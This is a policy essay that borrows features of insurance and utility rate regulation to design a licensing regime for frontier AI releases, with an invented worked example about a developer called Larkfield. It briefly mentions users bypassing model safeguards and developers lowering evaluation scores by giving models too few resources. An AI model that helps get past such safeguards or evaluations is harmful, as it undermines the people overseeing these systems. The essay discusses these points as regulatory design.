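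The figures for hosted models depend on harm building up gradually. In the theory, news about a product arrives continuously, so a regulator can act on early signs. Rate mistakes do build up gradually, since each month's bills add a little to the total. But a model could cause a catastrophe with no smaller incidents beforehand, and a regulator that relied on withdrawal would then be too late even if the model were hosted. Liability has a similar limit, because a developer can't pay more in damages than it has. Requiring approval before release is therefore easiest to defend where the release is irreversible, the harm could come without warning, and tests can tell good models from bad ones.

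*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) covers the cases in between, where a regulator learns the real effects only after an activity starts and can undo it only at a cost. It analyzes when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Many hosted models fall into this group, because thousands of businesses may have built products on a model by the time a problem appears. A promise not to reopen the decision would protect those businesses, much as an assurance that a commission won't cut the price protects a utility that has built a power plant. But the regulator would give up the power to reverse its approval, and that power makes it reasonable to approve a hosted model on thin evidence.

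## Which features of rate regulation could a release licence use?

A release licence could borrow much of the procedure of rate regulation but few of its calculations. The best-supported features are a deadline the regulator can't easily avoid, a rule that stops developers from splitting a large change into several small ones, and experienced staff. Provisional release could work for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not for published weights. No 2026 regime or proposal combines these features, and the American bills are not yet law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

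### Measuring each update from the last full review

A flex band lets an insurer make small rate changes without approval. The equivalent for AI would let a developer release small updates after notifying the regulator, and would require a full review only when a dangerous ability, such as hacking, had improved by more than a set amount. In California, insurers repeatedly file for 6.9% because the 7% threshold applies to each change separately. A release rule should therefore measure improvement from the last version that the regulator fully reviewed.

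None of the 2026 proposals does this. Anthropic's June framework (2026) would require a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" than any the developer has already deployed. Each improved model raises that baseline, so a developer that made only small improvements might never trigger the rule. The framework's six-monthly risk reports would cover the accumulated change, but possibly months after customers had started using the improved model.

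Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer first judges whether a change is substantial, and its safety framework must explain how it decides. The Act's definition of a substantial change is nearly circular, because a change counts only if it warrants a new assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reprinted with its comments, calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions but proposes none.

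Anthropic's framework would also require a report when a developer releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. A rule about ability alone would not cover this case. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor becomes more dangerous if the developer loosens the filter that blocks hacking requests.

The main weakness of this feature is that a model's abilities are harder to measure than a rate. A 6.9% rate increase is easy to verify, but a developer can get a low score on a hacking test by giving the model too little time or too few tools. The regulator would have to run some tests itself and cover several abilities, since a model might improve at biology while the rule covered only hacking. There is strong evidence that companies exploit thresholds. Nobody appears to have tested whether a cumulative rule stops them, but it would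 remove the reason to split an update into smaller ones.

### What happens when the clock runs out

A deadline matters only if something happens when the regulator misses it. The three possible outcomes fail in different ways.

| If the regulator misses the deadline | Closest example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | Deemer clauses; OpenAI's blueprint | An understaffed regulator lets dangerous models through, or refuses them to avoid missing the deadline |
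| The release stays barred | GPT-5.6 in June 2026, which had no deadline | The regulator can block a model by doing nothing |
| The developer may release it to a limited group | Federal wholesale electricity rates, which start after five months with refunds possible | The limited group is too large to be safe, or the limit becomes permanent |

Limited release best divides the pressure to finish a review between the developer and the regulator. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million a day from a general release and $3 million a day from selling only to vetted customers. If the release stayed barred, each day's delay would cost the developer $10 million and the regulator nothing. Under limited release, each day's delay would cost the developer $7 million, so it would still have good reason to answer questions quickly. The regulator would also have to accept some risk if it were late, which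 would give it a reason to finish.

This default should apply only to hosted models. For published weights, the release should stay barred after a missed deadline, because a limited release of weights stays limited only until one recipient leaks them.

No 2026 proposal uses limited release as the default. The FRONTIER Act sets a time limit on the government's emergency orders, so a developer is no longer bound once an order expires. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests that an emergency restriction should lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it.

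California's record is strong evidence that a deadline with easy exceptions does little, because insurers there agreed to waive it instead of risking a rejection. A release licence should allow one short extension, with published reasons, and no waivers. The regulator could still threaten to refuse a model if the developer didn't cooperate, so a refusal should need written reasons that a court can examine. The evidence on which outcome works best when the deadline expires is much weaker, because no one has compared the outcomes directly.

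### Provisional release for hosted models

State Farm charged an interim rate for more than a year while the regulator considered its request, and then owed refunds to customers who had paid too much. A developer could similarly release a hosted model on the condition that the regulator can restrict or withdraw it during a trial period.

The government has shown that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the June order followed the discovery of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, days after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic could not tell which customers the order covered, so it cut off everyone.

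A provisional release would work better if the developer had to identify its higher-risk customers before launch and show that it could switch off a single feature or group of users. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order this kind of partial shutdown, but the order would be useful only if the developer could carry it out.

Provisional release does not work for published weights, because nobody can recall them. Even for hosted models, withdrawal comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights.

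Provisional decisions also tend to last. State Farm's interim homeowners rate became its final rate, and a regulator might hesitate to withdraw a model once thousands of businesses depend on it. The trial period should therefore be short, and the approval should lapse unless the regulator confirms it. The evidence for interim approval is good where the possible harm is an overcharge, which can be refunded. For models, the evidence is mainly Fable's withdrawal.

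### A signed filing

Insurers file in a standard form, so Consumer Watchdog's actuary could recalculate State Farm's rate from the company's own data. A standard filing for a model might include its test scores with safeguards on and off, the time and tools it had in each test, who ran the tests, and what the developer expects to go wrong after release. One named person would sign the filing and face penalties for leaving out something important.

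California's AI law sets no form for safety frameworks, and Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing one that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone should have the power to settle disputes over what they redact.

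The bill puts its strictest signature requirement on the outside assessor, whose lead partner must certify that the assessment is accurate, leaves out nothing material and involved no conflict of interest. Developers must not knowingly mislead the public in their own reports, but no individual has to sign them. Anthropic's framework would instead require the developer to name the officer mainly accountable for safety and to certify each year that it had followed its own rules.

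A signature means less in a young field. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, so there is little agreement on what a competent signer must check. Even among actuaries, with a professional society and shared methods, State Farm's expert and its opponent's expert chose very different periods for the same trend. There is therefore fairly good evidence for a standard form but little for the signature.

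### A funded opponent

An intervenor looks for the best case against the developer's filing and can make the regulator answer it, whereas an evaluator gives an opinion on the developer's safety. In a release case, the intervenor might be a university laboratory or a non-profit with security clearance. It would study the evidence and the model on the developer's premises and file its objections by a fixed date.

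None of the 2026 proposals includes a funded opponent. The closest is the independent evaluator in Anthropic's framework, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random and pay them from a common industry fund.

It matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Bullock argues that when AI companies pay their own auditors, the auditors compete to cause the least trouble. Anthropic's leaked October bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for its yearly audits. This condition doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who finds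 too much may not get next year's contract.

An opponent could also object to everything to justify its funding, or leak dangerous details. A fixed fee would remove one reason to object, and a ban on copying documents would reduce leaks. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers impose such a ban on auditors.

Evidence from insurance is mixed, because neither Consumer Watchdog's estimate of the savings it achieved nor its critics' estimate of the delay it caused is reliable. The case for including an opponent in AI licensing rests more on METR's reviews, which found gaps in Anthropic's argument even though METR could not compel an answer.

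### Checking predictions afterwards

An insurer's next filing shows whether its last forecast was right. A developer could make forecasts that are just as easy to check, such as how often outside testers will get past its safeguards in the first 90 days after release. The regulator would compare them with what happened and take the results into account when reviewing the developer's next filing.

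The FRONTIER Act has part of this. An assessor would have to report if it found that a very large developer's earlier statement about its corrective measures was no longer accurate, and the assessor's own licence would depend on how well its past assessments held up. But the bill would not subject the developer's next model to a stricter review.

Fines for wrong predictions would probably be too weak. Suppose the regulator fines a developer $100 million × (p − x)², where p is the probability the developer gave for some failure, and x is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. This formula makes honesty the cheapest policy on average. A developer that privately believes the risk is 10% expects to pay

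- $9.0 million if it says 10%: 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- $9.6 million if it says 2%: 0.1 × (0.02 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.096

Understating the risk costs the developer only about $0.6 million, but the developer would gain $10 million if the lower figure led to approval one day sooner. Ofgem's menu for British energy networks had the same weakness.

A longer review next time would be a stronger deterrent, especially if the regulator judged many predictions together. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance for each of 20 separate failures, and the regulator lengthens the next review if two or more happen. The developer has about a 6% chance of a longer review if the true risk of each failure is 2%, and about a 61% chance if it is 10%.

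Developers might respond by making vague or easy predictions, so the regulator should choose the questions. Some failures may also be linked, which would make these probabilities less reliable. The method can only check failures common enough to count, which leaves out catastrophes. The evidence from rate regulation is moderately strong. Ofgem used such comparisons to show that British networks had forecast higher costs than they later expected, and insurers' statements show whether they regularly set aside too much for claims.

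### Approving a safety programme and supervising it

Under a multi-year rate plan, a utility goes through one rate case every four or five years. A licence could likewise approve a developer's whole safety programme for three years, including its tests, its security and the results that would make the developer stop. Only releases that went beyond the approved programme would need their own review. This would suit developers that release an update every few weeks.

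The FRONTIER Act relies on such programmes but doesn't require anyone to approve them in advance. Large developers would have to justify any significant change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, and Commerce could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time.

In a 2025 paper, Peter Wills argued that officials should supervise AI developers much as bank examiners supervise banks, with broad access to documents and staff and the power to delay, change or undo a release. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Teams of the same size for five frontier developers would total 75 to 100 people.

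Continuous supervision would cover the time between releases, when a developer may be using an unreleased model to build the next one. Supervisors could also ask unexpected questions, which are harder to prepare for than a standard form. But they would work closely with one company and mostly in secret, so the risk of capture is greater than in a public rate case. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. The evidence on utilities fits rotation between companies better than short careers, since experienced regulators were much better at spotting inflated costs. Tenekedjieva's findings on insurance commissioners support the waiting period.

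Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building up to approval in stages. Developers would first notify the government before a very large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need permission to start. Regulators could later use independent tests to decide whether to authorise release. A company that refused to take part could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, and developers now have several other ways to improve their models.

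A long approval could also make safety worse, because a developer with a three-year approval would keep whatever it saved on testing, just as a utility with a fixed rate keeps whatever it saves. Many utility plans set service targets for this reason, and a safety programme would need to set minimum amounts of testing and monitoring. The evidence that multi-year plans lower costs is modest and doesn't cover safety. The evidence for supervision comes from other industries and is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that bank supervisors had studied each bank closely but neglected risks that spread between banks.

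### Permission in exchange for promises

California's commissioner lets insurers use more generous pricing methods if they promise to sell more policies in risky areas. A licensing regulator could similarly approve a model with strong hacking abilities on condition that hospitals and water companies get it first and use it to find flaws in their own systems.

The FRONTIER Act has a limited version of this bargain. An emergency order could allow a model only with specified safeguards, and would have to state what the developer must do to have the order lifted. OpenAI's blueprint instead relies on federal purchasing, with agencies using only frontier models that have been through a recognised safety evaluation. This gives developers a commercial reason to have their models evaluated.

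The usual failure with conditional approvals is that the company gets its benefit before it keeps its promise, as California's insurers do. State Farm's interim rate had a better condition, because its parent had to put in $400 million at once. An AI developer should keep its promise before the regulator allows a wider release of its model.

A regulator that can trade approval for promises might also demand favours that have nothing to do with safety, so the law should list the conditions the regulator may impose. Trading approval for promises has the weakest evidence of the ten features. GAO found California's bargain too new to judge, and State Farm promised to keep certain policies for only a short time.

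### Public reasons and appeals

State Farm could read the case against its filing, and the public could read the final order. Anthropic had neither protection in June, and Bullock complains that the company got "no due process". The FRONTIER Act would fix much of this. Commerce would have to show the developer all the information behind an emergency order, publish its final orders with redactions, tell Congress about any order within three days, and answer a request to lift one within 14 days. Anthropic's framework would also make the regulator treat equally capable models alike.

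These rights mostly protect developers. Under the bill, Commerce would publish reasons for stopping a model but not for leaving one alone. The licensed verification organisations would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to Commerce for a possible emergency order. Members of the public could report safety incidents, but Commerce would not have to review their reports. Under prior approval, insurance regulators decide every filing, so the record includes the increases they allowed. A release licence should also require the regulator to give reasons for approvals.

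Some details would have to stay secret, because a public account of how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for this purpose. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports can challenge redactions in an assessor's report, and the Commerce Department would rule on the challenge within 30 days.

In rate regulation, the regulator decides first and the company can appeal afterwards. This order suits a danger that could spread in days. Anthropic's October bill would instead require the government to win in court before it could act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

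There is strong evidence that courts correct regulators. In 2021, for example, a California court overturned the commissioner's rate cut for State Farm, but the company had filed the case in December 2014. An appeal that slow would be useless to an AI developer, so the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the court set a schedule within ten days is important.

### Fees that pay for expert staff

The evidence that experienced regulators are better at keeping inflated costs out of utility rates supports spending money on staff. It is little help in deciding where the money should come from, though bank regulators commonly charge the companies they supervise.

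The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the register of their names and owners. According to Bullock, an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the bill as introduced includes no such sum. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. For a company with annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, the minimum for the bill's top tier, that is 1.2% of revenue.

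A regulator that depends on five companies for its budget may hesitate to upset them. The law should set the fee that funds the regulator as a share of revenue, so that the regulator gets the same amount whether it approves a model or refuses it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the cost of audits and evaluations could make it harder for start-ups to enter the frontier. A fee based on revenue would reduce that problem.

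### What to leave behind

A release licence should not guarantee developers a return on what they spend. Utilities earn a profit on capital, so a generous return encourages them to build too much. If developers earned a fixed return on safety spending, they would have the same reason to choose the most expensive tests over the most useful ones.

The regulator also should not control prices. A model's price is a poor indicator of whether it is dangerous, and raising prices would push more customers towards cheap Chinese models. Some scholars want utility-style rules to limit AI companies' market power, but a government can do that under a separate law.

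Utilities often have local monopolies, which are also a poor model for AI. Stigler thought companies value barriers against new competitors more than almost anything else a government can give them. The regulator should therefore judge whether a model is safe enough, not whether the market needs another developer.

Finally, regulators often settle rate cases somewhere between the two sides' figures without agreeing on a method. If one side wants a 30% increase and the other wants none, 17% may be a reasonable compromise. An AI regulator can compromise on who gets a model first, but it shouldn't settle a disagreement about the model's dangers by picking a point between the two sides' estimates.

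### One release through the whole design

Every name, date and number in this example is invented. Larkfield is a frontier developer with a three-year approval for its safety programme. An update needs only a notice if it scores less than 10 percentage points higher on a hacking test than the last fully reviewed version. A larger increase leads to a 45-day review, which the regulator can extend once by 15 days. Larkfield earns $10 million a day from a general release and $3 million a day from a limited one.

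| Date in 2028 | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | An update raises the score from 40% to 45% | Notice only |
| 18 February | Another raises it to 49% | Notice only |
| 3 April | Larkfield files for an update that scores 53%, and leaves out the results with safeguards off | **Slowed:** the regulator returns the filing |
| 10 April | Larkfield sends a complete filing | The 45-day clock starts |
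| 5 May | The funded opponent gets past the safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts | The regulator starts its own tests |
| 25 May | The regulator rules on Larkfield's request to publish the weights, and extends the rest of the review | **Refused** for the weights; **slowed** for the hosted model |
| 9 June | The clock runs out while the regulator is still testing Larkfield's repairs | **Limited** to 300 vetted organisations |
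| 8 August | The repaired safeguards pass | General release on Larkfield's servers |

The April update is only 4 points better than the one before, so Larkfield could have released it without a review if the rule had compared each version with its predecessor. But the regulator compares it with the last version it fully reviewed, January's starting point of 40%, and finds a gain of 13 points.

Larkfield had predicted that 1% of attacks would get past its safeguards. If that were true, the opponent would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in 12 of 200 attacks. With a test like this, the regulator can show within weeks that one of Larkfield's claims is wrong, but it can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

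The safeguards hardly matter to the decision on weights, because people who download the model can remove them. The regulator therefore uses the score with safeguards off, 53%, and refuses publication because the approved programme allows it only below 30%. The regulator publishes its reasons, and Larkfield has 30 days to go to court. Larkfield could also apply again if another company published an equally capable model, since publishing Larkfield's weights would then add less danger.

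Larkfield gets its limited release automatically on 9 June. Before it can sell to everyone, at least 40 of the 50 hospitals and water companies among the vetted organisations must have used the model to check their own systems. By 8 August, 44 have done so.

On 20 September a researcher finds a new way past the safeguards. The regulator orders Larkfield to turn off the model's hacking features for everyone except the vetted organisations. Larkfield already knows who they are, so it complies within hours, and other customers keep using the model for everything else. The regulator lifts the order nine days later, after testing a fix.

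Larkfield's wrong prediction also affects its next filing. The regulator will test the safeguards itself from the first day and will have 60 days to review the filing instead of 45. If it uses all that time, the extra 15 days will cost Larkfield $150 million, far more than the fines in the earlier example.

Over the whole review, Larkfield goes 67 days without selling the update and another 60 with limited sales, which costs it $1.09 billion if no customers pay for an older model in the meantime. A complete and accurate filing on 3 April could have won approval by 18 May, at a cost of $450 million. Larkfield's own mistakes and the regulator's slow testing of the repairs account for the other $640 million.

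Even the $450 million gives a developer a strong reason to file early or keep a model in-house. The regulator could shorten the wait by checking Larkfield's testing plans before training ends, leaving mainly the final results to review. Larkfield could still use the model internally throughout, and only supervisors with access to the company between filings would see how it was being used.
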